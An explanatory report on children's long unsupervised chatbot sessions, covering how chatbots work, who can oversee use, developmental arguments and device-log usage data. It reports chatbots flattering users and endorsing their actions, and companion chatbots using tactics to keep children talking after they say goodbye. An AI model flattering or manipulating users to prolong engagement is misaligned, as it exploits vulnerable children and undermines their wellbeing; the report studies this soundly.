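# Oversight of children's long unsupervised sessions with companion and homework chatbots

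## What companion and homework chatbots are, and who can oversee their use

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in text or speech. Children use chatbots for homework, entertainment, advice and company, often on their own phones or laptops and with no adult taking part. Some of these conversations last for hours. Overseeing a conversation means being able to notice that it has run too long or turned harmful, and being able to intervene. Several parties could do this, including the company that runs the chatbot and the child's parents, but each sees only part of what happens.

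Chatbots date back to ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and returning scripted lines. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, notes that ELIZA's answers to unscripted questions were often repetitive or incoherent. Current chatbots run on large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, then train further by rewarding replies that people prefer. Because people tend to like being agreed with, this can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user.

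### Companions, assistants and homework chatbots

A companion chatbot is one that its maker markets mainly for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. Replika is an example, and so is Character.AI, which stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025. An assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that its maker markets for tasks and information. A homework chatbot is an assistant or a dedicated tutoring program that a child uses for schoolwork, so ChatGPT counts as one when a child does algebra homework with it.

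Classifying chatbots by their marketing is crude, but researchers can do it consistently. Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Talking to machines*, a survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 for eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. They found that 8 percent had ever used a companion. Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a survey for the US group Common Sense Media, asked teenagers about "digital friends or characters" to text or talk with, told them to leave out homework helpers, and found that 72 percent had used one. The two samples differ in country and age, but much of the gap probably comes from the definitions. A teenager who talks over her day with ChatGPT can count as a companion user only in the American survey.

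Legislators face the same choice. The Congressional Research Service compares the definitions in several US bills. One, the CHAT Act, would cover software that "exists for the primary purpose" of simulating friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic talk, which seems to exclude ChatGPT. The GUARD Act, in the version a Senate committee reported, would cover a chatbot that "simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction with the user". A court could conceivably read that to include an assistant that a teenager confides in every night.

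Companion chatbots have features of their own. According to the University of Technology Sydney (2026), the company or other users write the characters in advance, including friends, romantic partners and anime figures, and give each a fixed personality. UNICEF's *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* adds that companion apps can send the first message, leave voice notes, share "selfies" and accept virtual gifts that the user pays for. In a brief on companions, the American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) contrasts them with general-purpose AI, describing companions as "designed for attachment, not just engagement".

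Companions and assistants now have many other features in common. Assistants have acquired memory, voices and a personal tone, and *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of companion software, observes that both increasingly run on the same underlying systems. People also use each kind for the other's purposes. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 202 people who used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Some used Replika as a writing assistant and some confided in ChatGPT. The participants were adults, with average ages in the thirties, and were chosen for heavy use, so the study shows that this crossover happens but gives little evidence of how often. Better evidence about children comes from the survey by Herbert and colleagues, in which half of the assistant users had used one for some personal or social reason,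 a broad category that ranges from advice on physical health to chatting about feelings.

### What happens in a session

Suppose a fourteen-year-old opens an assistant to factor a quadratic equation. Each exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The app gathers the text from which the model will work: hidden instructions from the company (engineers call them the system prompt), any stored facts from earlier chats, the conversation so far, and the new message.
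2. The model generates a reply in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and each dependent on all the text before it.
3. The app displays the reply and adds it to the conversation.
4. When the girl writes again, the whole text goes back in, one exchange longer.

Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the technical documentation for the Claude assistant, describes this loop, and other chatbots built on language models work in much the same way. The chat window does not display the hidden instructions, but Anthropic publishes a version of Claude's. It supplies current information and, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, encourages habits such as discussing topics factually. In a companion app, the instructions would typically also describe the character the model plays.

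A chatbot's basic mechanism does not distinguish homework from personal problems. If a girl finishes an equation and then types that her best friend has stopped answering her messages, the same model replies in the same window, with the algebra still in the text above. A company can add a check that detects the change of subject and alters the chatbot's behaviour. The text also doesn't show that it is one in the morning unless the app inserts the time.

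The model can take in only a limited amount of text, though a child is unlikely to reach the limit in an evening. Anthropic gives the limit as a million tokens for its larger current models and 200,000 for some others. At about three words to every four tokens, and a fast pace of a hundred words a minute from child and chatbot together, even 200,000 tokens allows some 25 hours of chat. Past the limit, an app can drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, and carry on. Quality suffers long before then, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the text grows. The chatbot company's instructions also stay the same length as the conversation grows, which may be part of the reason safeguards can weaken in long chats.

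Memory connects one session to the next. When ChatGPT first got the feature in April 2024, it mostly stored what users explicitly asked it to keep. A year later, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process that draws on many past chats to build and update a picture of the user without being asked. Depending on the plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on files and connected apps such as email, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. So the girl who comes back a week later may not need to explain who the friend is. This saves time on schoolwork, but it matters more for companionship, because a shared past is a large part of what makes an exchange feel like a relationship.

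A homework session usually ends when the assignment is done, but a conversation for company has no such stopping point. In *Roleplaying by LLM*, a software developer's notes on building role-play with language models, Bicking (2024) found it easy to have the model signal that a conversation was over, but the program then had nowhere else for the player to go. A chatbot answers every message, often ending with a question or an offer. In research that the Congressional Research Service cites, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that several companion chatbots responded to a user's goodbye with tactics to prolong the exchange, and that users did keep chatting.

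### What "unsupervised" can mean

People who worry about unsupervised use can have quite different situations in mind:

- No adult is in the room.
- No adult is aware that the child uses the chatbot, or uses it for company. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, a 2025 study of parents and child development experts, describes both groups as often unaware of children's companion use (*Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) also notes that designers rarely consult them).
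- No adult is able to see the text, because the account is the child's own or the child has deleted the chat.
- No software is checking the conversation for signs of danger.

A session can be supervised in one of these ways and unsupervised in the others. A boy sitting a metre from his father at the kitchen table may be typing to a companion chatbot in another browser tab without his father noticing. A girl alone in her bedroom at midnight may be using a service that would flag talk of suicide but not late-night use. A family rule that laptops stay in the living room puts an adult nearby but doesn't change who can read the conversation. An automatic alert to a parent works even with the bedroom door shut, provided the software detects the danger.

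### Who could oversee a session

The model has the most direct access to the conversation because it receives the text as input. It can decline a request, suggest a break or point to a helpline. Its developer can also make some rules hard for users to get around by arguing. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a ranking of instructions by authority, with a small set of prohibitions that neither users nor outside developers can override. But the model has no information about the child's age, sleep or friends beyond what the child has typed or the company has supplied.

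The provider (the company that runs the service) holds the fullest record of a child's use. It can store every message with its time, the length of each session and how often the child returns, and it can use other software to search that record for signs of trouble. Some of this happens whatever the user's settings are. OpenAI states that turning off ChatGPT's memory does not stop limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. The provider also has a commercial interest in the child coming back, and outsiders mostly learn only what it chooses to publish. For this reason, Virginia's legislative commission on technology (JCOTS) recommended mandatory transparency, which its *Supplementary Report* (2026) presents as a condition of independent, public oversight.

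A phone's operating system can count the minutes spent in an app and close it at a set hour, and an app store can block downloads by age, but neither ordinarily monitors the conversation. Counting minutes by app also misses much chatbot use, because many chatbots are built into other products. *The Rise of AI Companions*, a policy brief from the Toronto children's hospital SickKids, finds them in browsers, search engines, social media, voice assistants and toys. A phone may record an hour with Snapchat's chatbot only as an hour of Snapchat.

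Parents can see the child, which no one else on this list can, except teachers during school hours, but they don't necessarily see the chat. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,489 Reddit posts from teenagers' forums with 139 from parenting forums, all about young people's use of chatbots for company or support. Sexual or age-inappropriate content came up as a risk in 47 percent of the parenting posts and 6 percent of the teenagers' posts, while emotional support came up as a benefit in 5 percent of the parenting posts and 27 percent of the teenagers'. The paper's explanation is that hours of chat every night leave a trace outside the conversation and explicit messages stand out when a parent reads the log, whereas venting about a friend does neither. That is plausible, though the parents and teenagers were not from the same families, and a parent who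 has just found something alarming is more likely to post. The parents' own methods fit the explanation, since 39 percent of their posts described restricting use and 37 percent described monitoring it, while only four posts in all described joining in.

Schools can see what happens on their own accounts and machines. Many children get Microsoft's Copilot through school laptops, according to Common Sense Media's slides on *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, which also describe most schools as still working out their policies. A teacher may also see the finished homework and sometimes guess how the pupil produced it. The school can't see what the pupil does on their own phone in the evening.

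Regulators work from complaints, research and documents they can compel, and do not watch sessions. In October 2025 Australia's regulator, eSafety, required four companion providers (Chai, Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi) to describe in detail their safety systems, processes and resources. Regulators can use such powers only over services the law covers. In Britain, the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that talks only one-to-one with its user, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography, according to *AI chatbots and online regulation* by the regulator, Ofcom. Ofcom could not use the Act against such a chatbot, however long a child's sessions ran.

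### The kinds of evidence

No single party, including researchers, sees both the child and the full record of the chats. Researchers can use each kind of evidence to answer a different question.

| Evidence | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental theory | Why might age and long sessions matter? | Predicts effects without measuring them |
| Device logs and keystroke records | How long do children chat, and when? | Covers only families who agree to the recording |
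| Surveys | How many children use chatbots, and for what? | Relies on memory and candour |
| Forum posts | What comforts and troubles do users describe? | Gives no rates for children in general |
| Experiments and follow-up studies | Does use change mood, loneliness or learning? | Often short, and often with adults |
| Court records | What happened in a particular case? | Covers the gravest cases, with many claims untested |
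| Product tests | How does a chatbot respond to an apparent child? | Testers follow scripts that children may not |
| Measurements of age checks | How often does a check mistake a child for an adult? | Children who want to get past a check may do better than test subjects |
| Laws and investigations | What must companies do, and what have they disclosed? | A duty on paper may not be met in practice |

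This evidence can have serious weaknesses. Herbert and colleagues recruited children through their parents from a commercial panel, and they warn that a child who hides companion use from a parent may also hide it from the survey. Forum posts avoid that problem. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, drew 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers and found accounts of guilt and grief over chatbots that the writers knew to be artificial. Such posts show that these reactions occur but not how common they are, because people who feel little about a chatbot have little reason to write about it. The Congressional Research Service observes that most of what is known about effects over years comes from short studies or from the companies themselves.

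## Why age and long sessions might matter: the developmental arguments

There is little long-term evidence about children and chatbots, so much of the debate rests on developmental psychology, which is based mostly on research on children interacting with other people. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Prinstein (2025) argues that this older research justifies acting before long-term studies are available. Prinstein is chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association, which issued two advisories that year. The June advisory covered adolescents and AI in general. Kaminske, in *AI and Adolescent Well-Being*, summarises it as treating AI as neither all good nor all bad, and as warning that advice for a 12-year-old may not suit a 16-year-old. The November advisory, *Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots and Wellness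 Applications* (2025), covers people of all ages who use chatbots for their mental health.

The arguments for harm are chains of cause and effect, and each chain leads to a prediction that researchers could check.

### Young children and trust

Young children treat many objects as alive, which is a normal part of growing up. But unlike a stuffed rabbit, a chatbot answers. The worry is that a child will take its fluent replies as a sign of feelings, grow close to it, trust it, and then follow its advice even when the advice is bad.

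In *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, a 2026 opinion article in a paediatrics journal, Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker cite a 2021 study of children aged 6 to 10. In it, 65 percent thought an AI assistant could be a friend and 41 percent would trust one with a secret. The study concerned a voice assistant much less fluent than current chatbots. For the last step in the argument, Prinstein cites an experiment in which a talking doll influenced children's moral judgements.

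Some children understand that a chatbot is a program but still treat it as if it had feelings. Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies of under-18s and found that children held both views at once in eight of them. A child could say that people had programmed the chatbot and then ask it whether it was happy. If knowing the facts doesn't stop a child from treating a chatbot as a friend, a notice repeating them may not do much either.

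The same review found no intimate disclosure among children under about six. It found romantic attachment only among teenagers, and that finding rests on one study. So the youngest children may be the most credulous without being the most attached. If the argument is right, children who think a chatbot has more feelings should follow its bad advice more often than other children their age, and this credulity should fade with age.

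### Teenagers and approval

According to Prinstein, the brain regions that respond to attention and praise mature quickly around puberty, while the prefrontal cortex, which restrains impulses, does not fully mature until the mid-twenties. A sycophantic chatbot offers approval in almost every reply. A teenager would find this more rewarding than an adult would and have more trouble stopping, so her sessions would get longer. She might also come to prefer the chatbot's approval to that of other people, who give it less reliably.

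There is good evidence that chatbots give users approval. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, and that users trusted and preferred the flattering versions. But those users had an average age of 38, so the experiments can't show whether teenagers respond more strongly, as the developmental argument claims.

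*Blunted Reward Responsiveness During Social Feedback*, a pilot study of socially anxious adolescents, notes that earlier research consistently found a stronger brain response to expected rewards in adolescents than in adults. Its own participants, who believed that peers were evaluating them, showed a weaker response while waiting for a social reward than when the result came. The earlier finding may therefore not fit socially anxious teenagers, who are among those people most expect to take to chatbots. Solitude could matter too. *Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning* reports that after a short time alone, adolescents sought rewards more and relied more on each piece of feedback. It is plausible that the same happens to a teenager who chats with a bot alone all evening, but this is still a guess.

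It is also unclear whether praise from a chatbot is the kind of reward this research describes. *The developing adolescent brain* explains that adolescents' self-worth depends increasingly on what their peers think. A chatbot is not one of those peers, and its praise may lose its effect if it comes no matter what the user says. Researchers could test this by giving teenagers and adults flattering and plain versions of the same chatbot. If the developmental argument is right, flattery will lengthen sessions in both groups, but more among the teenagers.

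### Friendship without arguments

Children learn to compromise and to see another person's side by disagreeing with friends, misreading them and making up. A companion chatbot mostly gives in, so a child who spends a lot of time with one gets less practice and may start to expect people to be just as agreeable. When friends are less agreeable, the child goes back to the chatbot. The theoretical paper *Artificial Intelligence Connectedness* describes this as a vicious circle, but ties it to long-term, exclusive reliance and to how companies currently design their models.

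The argument contains two claims. One is that the child loses practice, which would take many hours. The other is that the child learns a bad lesson, which could happen quickly. Cheng and colleagues found that adults were less willing to make up after a quarrel following a single conversation with a flattering model. In *AI Chatbots Tend Toward Flattery. Why That’s Bad for Students*, Sparks (2026) reports that Pranav Khadpe, one of the researchers, compared such a chatbot to an instructor who gives you the answer whenever you get stuck. Sparks also quotes a primary school teacher in New York who finds that pupils who use chatbots have become less willing to sort out problems among themselves. This is one teacher's impression, and children who dislike conflict may be more likely to take up chatbots.

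Children have plenty of arguments at school, so an evening hour with an agreeable chatbot might not make much difference. To find out, researchers could follow children who start the year with similar friendships and social skills. If agreeable companions do hinder social development, heavy users should handle disagreements worse a year later than children who spent as many hours on solitary games. If agreeableness is the cause, a companion that sometimes disagreed should do less harm.

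### Sleep, friends and study

Prinstein argues that adolescents are not building social skills with people during the hours they spend with a chatbot. This is a loss only if they would otherwise have spent that time with people, and they might have spent it watching television.

The simplest argument concerns sleep. A chatbot will still answer at two in the morning, when a teenager's friends are asleep. Namvarpour and colleagues imagine a teenager using one at that hour to type a secret she can't tell anyone. School starts at the same time the next day, so she sleeps less, and her mood and attention suffer. The topic makes little difference, because an hour of algebra help at 1 a.m. takes as much time from sleep as an hour of role-play. The American Psychological Association lists a change in sleep among the signs parents should watch for, but it doesn't present evidence that chatbots cause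 one.

If chatting displaces sleep, the same child should sleep less on nights when she chats longer, but if it only replaces late-night videos, her sleep shouldn't change. Studies of friendship and homework need the same comparison. A daily total of chatbot minutes isn't enough, because it doesn't show what the child gave up.

### Homework without the effort

Pupils learn partly by struggling to remember, choose and work things out. If a chatbot does this for them, they can hand in good work and retain little of it. Kaminske gives the example of note-taking, in which deciding what to write down is a step in learning that an AI summary removes, but accepts that a pupil short of time may sometimes reasonably skip it. Radesky and colleagues add that pupils who hand over this work may also lose the chance to learn to trust their own ideas.

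If this argument is right, pupils will do better while they have the chatbot and worse on a later test without it. The drop should shrink or disappear if the chatbot gives hints and withdraws them as the pupil improves, a method teachers call scaffolding. Trials of AI tutors can test this directly. Longer sessions are not necessarily worse, since copying an answer takes a minute and working through a problem with hints may take half an hour.

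### What a child might gain

Some of the same features could help. A boy who wants to tell a friend that he feels left out can try several versions on a chatbot without hurting anyone. The American Psychological Association says that practising introductions this way might help someone with social anxiety, if they then practise with people. That condition suggests testing whether children who rehearse a hard conversation are more likely to go on and have it. If they are less likely to, the rehearsal has become a substitute.

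Children may also find it easier to confide in a chatbot. Berkane and colleagues cite research in which teenagers expected a chatbot to listen well because it had no emotions, and to keep secrets because it was outside their social world. The company that runs it may keep the text, however. The American Psychological Association acknowledges that a chatbot may be the only outlet that feels private to a child in an unsafe home. Chatbots are also available when adults are not. The Jed Foundation's *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support* observes that a chatbot can feel easier than approaching an adult or waiting for an appointment. If this benefit is real, children with no one else to ask should be more likely to get help eventually, including from people.

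Another argument concerns play. Parents and experts interviewed for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* compared romantic role-play to fan fiction and playing with dolls, and many thought banning it was unrealistic. Jayathilake and Ma found several studies in which younger children used chatbots as partners in games and stories. The hope is that children invent more when something answers them. Researchers could test this by comparing the stories children make with and without a chatbot.

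The hardest disagreement is over isolated and anxious teenagers. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) sees a particular opportunity for those who are socially anxious or have no adult they trust. *AI Chatbots* (2026), guidance for parents from the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, warns that companions are not safe for children and that teenagers with anxiety or depression may be especially vulnerable. Both could be right about different teenagers. If so, the benefits to some and harms to others might nearly cancel out in an average across all of them.

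### Long sessions, or what happens in them

In the main study of *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology read excerpts from real Character.AI chats, donated by users aged 13 to 21, and judged what was acceptable. Parents tended to react to single events, such as a mention of suicide or flirting, while the experts gave more weight to patterns, such as repeated talk of self-harm or growing dependence. Twelve participants would accept romantic role-play under certain conditions, and six thought it wrong for anyone under 18. Participants also considered the child's maturity, the apparent age of the character, and whether the child or the chatbot was leading the conversation.

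The participants judged transcripts without knowing how the children fared afterwards, and a relevant degree was enough to count as an expert. The interviews show where fairly well-informed adults would worry, which may not be where harm begins. The difference between the two groups still matters for oversight, because software that checks one message at a time can catch an event but will miss a pattern across messages.

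The experts treated time spent as the clearest early sign of trouble. One of them said that several hours a day could interfere with school, family and hobbies. But there are several reasons why long sessions and harm might go together:

- **Duration itself.** The hours come out of sleep or time with friends, whatever the child and chatbot discuss.
- **Content.** More replies give more chances for a bad one. Suppose that one reply in a thousand is harmful (an invented figure) and that each reply carries the same risk. A child who receives 20 replies has about a 2 percent chance of seeing a harmful one, and a child who receives 300 has about a 26 percent chance.
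- **Purpose.** Two hours on an essay and two hours with a simulated boyfriend are the same length and have little else in common. The purpose can also change partway through a session.
- **Prior vulnerability.** An unhappy child may chat for longer because she is unhappy. The chatbot may then make things worse, and the American Psychological Association calls chatbots amplifiers of existing vulnerabilities. A child with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for instance, can ask for reassurance again and again and get it every time.

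A time limit would help most with the first of these and somewhat with harmful content. It would do little for a child whose long sessions are only a symptom of another problem, though a long session would still be a good reason to ask how she is. Researchers could separate the causes by comparing the same child on days with long and short sessions, and by comparing children who chat for the same amount of time about different things.

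### Loneliness as cause and effect

Prinstein's testimony states that studies of adolescents consistently link using AI for companionship with greater loneliness, but the footnote cites only one unpublished manuscript, about young adults. Even a solid correlation would fit three explanations. The displacement hypothesis is that chatting replaces human contact and makes the child lonelier. The compensation hypothesis is that lonely children turn to chatbots for company they lack, and may get some relief. Under mutual reinforcement, loneliness leads to chatting, which deepens the loneliness. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* describes a further possibility, enhancement, in which people who already have good relationships gain the most.

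One survey can't separate these accounts, but repeated measurements of the same children might. Suppose that researchers record each child's loneliness and chat time every month, as differences from that child's own average, and fit two equations:

loneliness next month = *a* × loneliness now + *b* × chat now

chat next month = *c* × chat now + *d* × loneliness now

The numbers *a* and *c* measure how long each tends to persist. The other two distinguish the hypotheses.

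| Hypothesis | Effect of loneliness on later chat (*d*) | Effect of chat on later loneliness (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | About zero | Positive |
| Compensation | Positive | Zero or negative |
| Mutual reinforcement | Positive | Positive |

Mutual reinforcement can occur without a runaway spiral. In this simple model, with *a* and *c* below 1, the effects keep growing only if *b* × *d* is larger than (1 − *a*) × (1 − *c*). If *a* and *c* are 0.5 and *b* and *d* are 0.2, the two products are 0.04 and 0.25, so the effects of a bad month fade, though more slowly than they would have without the chatbot. People who warn of a vicious circle therefore need to show the size of the effects as well as their direction.

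The timing of the measurements matters too. A chatbot could cheer a child up for an evening but leave her lonelier months later. Prinstein cites research that points this way, with short-term relief in adults but worse loneliness in the longer run. Monthly questionnaires would miss the relief. Outside events can also mislead researchers, because a child whose classmates start bullying her may become lonelier and chat more as a result of the bullying. Randomly assigning children to use a companion or not would deal with this, but few researchers would want to give lonely children a companion for months. Asking a random half of existing users to cut down seems easier to justify.

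Displacement also requires chatbot use to reduce time with other people. *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults* examined this, but it relied on users' own judgments of whether chatting had replaced offline contact, and its participants were adults.

### Earlier alarms about screens

Sceptics see the case against chatbots as a repeat of earlier warnings about television, video games and social media. Each prompted fears of lost sleep, lost friends and shortened attention. The developmental explanations were plausible, but the warnings often went well beyond the evidence. Researchers spent years arguing over correlations that were often small and could reflect causation in either direction. Prinstein draws the opposite lesson from social media, which he believes harmed young people while lawmakers waited.

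The usual argument for treating chatbots differently from television is that they respond to the child. Prinstein contrasts them with cartoon characters, which can't respond or simulate empathy. Participants in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* made a similar point about role-play, in which the child is inside the story and may find it more real. This is a good reason not to assume that reassuring findings about television apply to chatbots. It is a weaker reason to expect harm, because responding to the child also makes a chatbot useful for rehearsing a conversation or learning algebra. It isn't entirely new either, since video games respond to players and people on social media reply to each other. But a chatbot replies personally to every message, at any hour, for as long as the child continues.

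Researchers can test how much it matters that a chatbot answers back. They could give some teenagers a story to read and let others act out the same story with a chatbot for the same length of time. If the replies matter, the second group should find it harder to stop and be more influenced by how the characters treat each other.

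## How long children chat: device logs and keystroke records

Several arguments about harm depend on how long and how late children chat. Children often misjudge their own screen time, so researchers have turned to passive sensing, which automatically records what a person does on a device.

Two studies of American children's chatbot use draw on data from Aura, an app that parents pay for and install on a child's phone or tablet. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) measured how many children used chatbot apps and for how many minutes. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues), published five months later, examined what children typed. The families in both studies come from the same pool of Aura customers, so the second study is not an independent check on the first.

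### How Aura records chatbot use

Aura offers families an optional replacement keyboard that records what the child types and in which app. Users can switch it off at any time. The usage study also used network traffic, but only for ChatGPT. Aura can see this traffic because it routes the device's connection through its own virtual private network.

The usage data run from September 2024 to the start of April 2025, excluding the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays. The researchers kept children who had at least 14 days of keyboard records, including 10 school days, which left 6,488 children aged 4 to 17. They counted only apps whose main purpose is generative AI, which leaves out chatbots built into other apps, such as Snapchat's.

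### Minutes per day

Of the children, 31.9 percent had used at least one such app. The share rose with age, from 5.6 percent of those aged 4 to 7 and 9.4 percent at 8 and 9, to 20.5 percent at 10 to 12, 42.0 percent at 13 and 14, and 50.4 percent at 15 to 17. Among users, 79 percent used ChatGPT, 11 percent used the homework chatbot Gauth, 8 percent used the companion chatbot PolyBuzz, and 6 percent used Character.AI, also a companion chatbot.

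Most users spent very little time on chatbots. The mean was 2.37 minutes a day, but the median was 0.18 minutes (11 seconds), or about 25 minutes over the whole study. Chatbot apps took up 0.4 percent of the children's smartphone time, and for every 100 minutes on social apps they spent about a minute and a half on chatbots.

| Period | Children who ever used a chatbot app then | Mean minutes a day among users | Median | Highest user |
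|---|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 31.9% | 2.37 | 0.18 | 172.5 |
| Weekdays | 29.8% | 2.23 | 0.18 | 183.0 |
| Weekends | 22.8% | 2.71 | 0.10 | 286.3 |
| School hours (8 am to 3 pm) | 21.3% | 0.71 | 0.04 | 90.6 |
| After school (3 pm to 10 pm) | 25.5% | 1.24 | 0.08 | 123.1 |
| Night (10 pm to 4 am) | 12.5% | 0.56 | 0 | 84.3 |

The median user typed less at weekends than on weekdays, but the weekend mean was higher because a few heavy users typed much more. The increase came from children aged 10 to 14, whose weekend means were around three minutes, while 15- to 17-year-olds averaged slightly less at weekends than on weekdays. One explanation is that many children do a little homework with a chatbot during the week and a few, mostly younger, have long chats for fun at weekends. This is a guess, because the usage study did not record what the children were chatting about.

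Night-time use was the least common, though 22 percent of 15- to 17-year-olds had chatted between 10 pm and 4 am at least once. On weekdays, school hours and after-school hours together account for 1.95 of the 2.23 minutes, which leaves at most 0.28 minutes for the night. Since the average over all nights was 0.56 minutes, the weekend average must have been roughly 1.3 minutes. Much of the late chatting therefore seems to happen when there is no school the next morning. This is mildly reassuring about sleep, but little can be inferred from these averages about individual children who chat late on school nights.

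The abstract of the usage study puts the heaviest users at over 40 minutes a day. This matches a figure that Maheux and colleagues calculated for weekends, the mean plus three standard deviations (a measure of spread). The same calculation for all days gives about 34 minutes. Because the data are so lopsided, neither figure shows how many children exceeded it. However, the mean limits how many users could have averaged an hour a day. It was 2.37 minutes, and 4 percent of users averaging an hour would have pushed it higher even if all the others had spent no time chatting. So fewer than 4 percent of users, or about 1 percent of all the children, can have averaged that much. The heaviest user averaged nearly three hours a day, and one 13- or 14-year-old averaged more than four and three-quarter hours per weekend day.

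### How a low average can hide long sessions

The usage study reports daily averages and doesn't report how long any single session lasted. This matters a great deal for the question of long sessions, as a worked example shows. The 6,488 children contributed 914,812 days of data, or about 141 days each. Suppose a boy typed to a companion for 90 minutes on each of four days and never opened it otherwise. His average would be:

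(4 × 90) ÷ 141 ≈ 2.6 minutes a day

A child who chats on only four long evenings in seven months can have almost the same daily average as a girl who types algebra questions for two and a half minutes every day. Both averages are close to the mean for all users. The low averages therefore rule out long daily sessions for nearly all of these children, but a fair number could still have an occasional very long evening. Whether those evenings matter depends on the kind of harm. Four evenings in seven months won't damage a child's social skills, but they give a chatbot enough time to give bad advice to a child in distress.

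Typing time also understates the length of a session, because most of a chat is reading and waiting. Suppose a child types nine-word messages, about the mean in the content study, at 36 words a minute, and reads 100-word replies at 200 words a minute. The typing speed, reading speed and reply length are invented but plausible. In each exchange she would type for 15 seconds and read for 30, so the session would last three times as long as the typing. At that ratio, the boy's 90 minutes of typing would be a session of four and a half hours, and the mean of 2.37 minutes would be about seven. The gap is probably wider for homework, since a pupil can photograph a worksheet, type "solve this" and spend ten minutes reading the answer.

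### What children type

The content study covers 3,363 children who had used at least one chatbot app, and runs from January to September 2025. Its unit is the user-app-day, meaning everything one child types into one app on one calendar day. A girl who uses ChatGPT and Character.AI on Tuesday and only ChatGPT on Wednesday contributes three user-app-days. The researchers chose whole days because any rule for separating sessions would have been arbitrary. As a result, 200 messages sent in one sitting are counted the same way as 20 messages sent on each of ten occasions that day.

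The data covered 42,355 user-app-days. The median user appeared on four of 273 days. The median user-app-day had six messages, while the mean was about 45 and the maximum was 2,865. Even at ten seconds for each message and its reply, 2,865 messages would take about eight hours. One child may have chatted for an exceptionally long time that day, or several people may have shared a tablet.

The researchers had too much text to read by hand, so they had a language model from OpenAI label it. They first drew up a list of 11 themes, partly from the categories in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* and partly from reading samples. Two people then labelled records independently. On the 40 records that both labelled in the final round, they agreed 80 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After settling their disagreements,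 the researchers had a benchmark of 360 records for testing the model. The model's F1 score, averaged over the themes, was 0.81. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the correct labels it found, and a score of 1 is perfect.

That is good enough for comparing common themes, but less reliable for rare ones. If the model had wrongly attached a theme to 1 percent of the user-app-days, it would have added more than 400 false cases. That is few compared with the 26,343 days of tool use, but about a third of the 1,292 days on which children sought support for sadness or anxiety.

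| Theme | Share of user-app-days | Share of users | User-app-days per user with the theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use as a tool | 62% | 83% | 9.4 |
| Violence | 15% | 21% | 9.2 |
| Sexual role-play | 15% | 16% | 11.8 |
| Other role-play | 9% | 18% | 6.0 |
| Romantic role-play | 8% | 15% | 7.1 |
| Friend-like talk | 6% | 25% | 3.1 |
| Support for sadness or anxiety | 3% | 12% | 3.1 |
| Practice for real conversations | 3% | 15% | 2.4 |

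A user-app-day can have several theme labels, and a single instance is enough for each. "Tool" covers any question or task, so the 62 percent figure includes more than schoolwork. "Violence" is also broad. It includes a fictional character blocking a punch, but the coders also reported seeing a lot of explicit violent sexual role-play.

The last column, which divides each theme's days by its users, is the most useful for assessing emotional reliance. A quarter of the children talked to a chatbot like a friend at some point, but on only about three user-app-days on average. Fewer children engaged in sexual role-play, but those who did returned to it about four times as often. These averages may reflect a few very frequent users. Explicit requests for emotional support were rarer than the public debate might suggest. Maheux and colleagues suggest that their sample or labels may have missed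 some requests, or that children may deal with distress through role-play instead of asking for help.

Children's use of the apps only partly matched the marketing. They mostly used companions such as PolyBuzz and CHAI for role-play and ChatGPT as a tool. But because ChatGPT was so popular, more than 450 of its users also treated it as a friend, more than 250 sought support for sadness or anxiety, and more than 100 engaged in romantic role-play. Children who sought friendship or support often used the same app as a tool on the same day. This fits the example of the girl who finishes her algebra and then mentions her friend, although the two uses could also have been hours apart.

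#### Age

Younger children used chatbots as tools less often, and their chats more often involved violence or sexual or romantic role-play. At 16 and 17, about 80 percent of user-app-days involved tool use, 6 to 8 percent involved violence, and 2 to 8 percent involved sexual or romantic role-play. Among children under 12, 47 to 53 percent of user-app-days involved tool use, 15 to 24 percent involved violence, 11 to 19 percent involved sexual role-play, and 6 to 14 percent involved romantic role-play.

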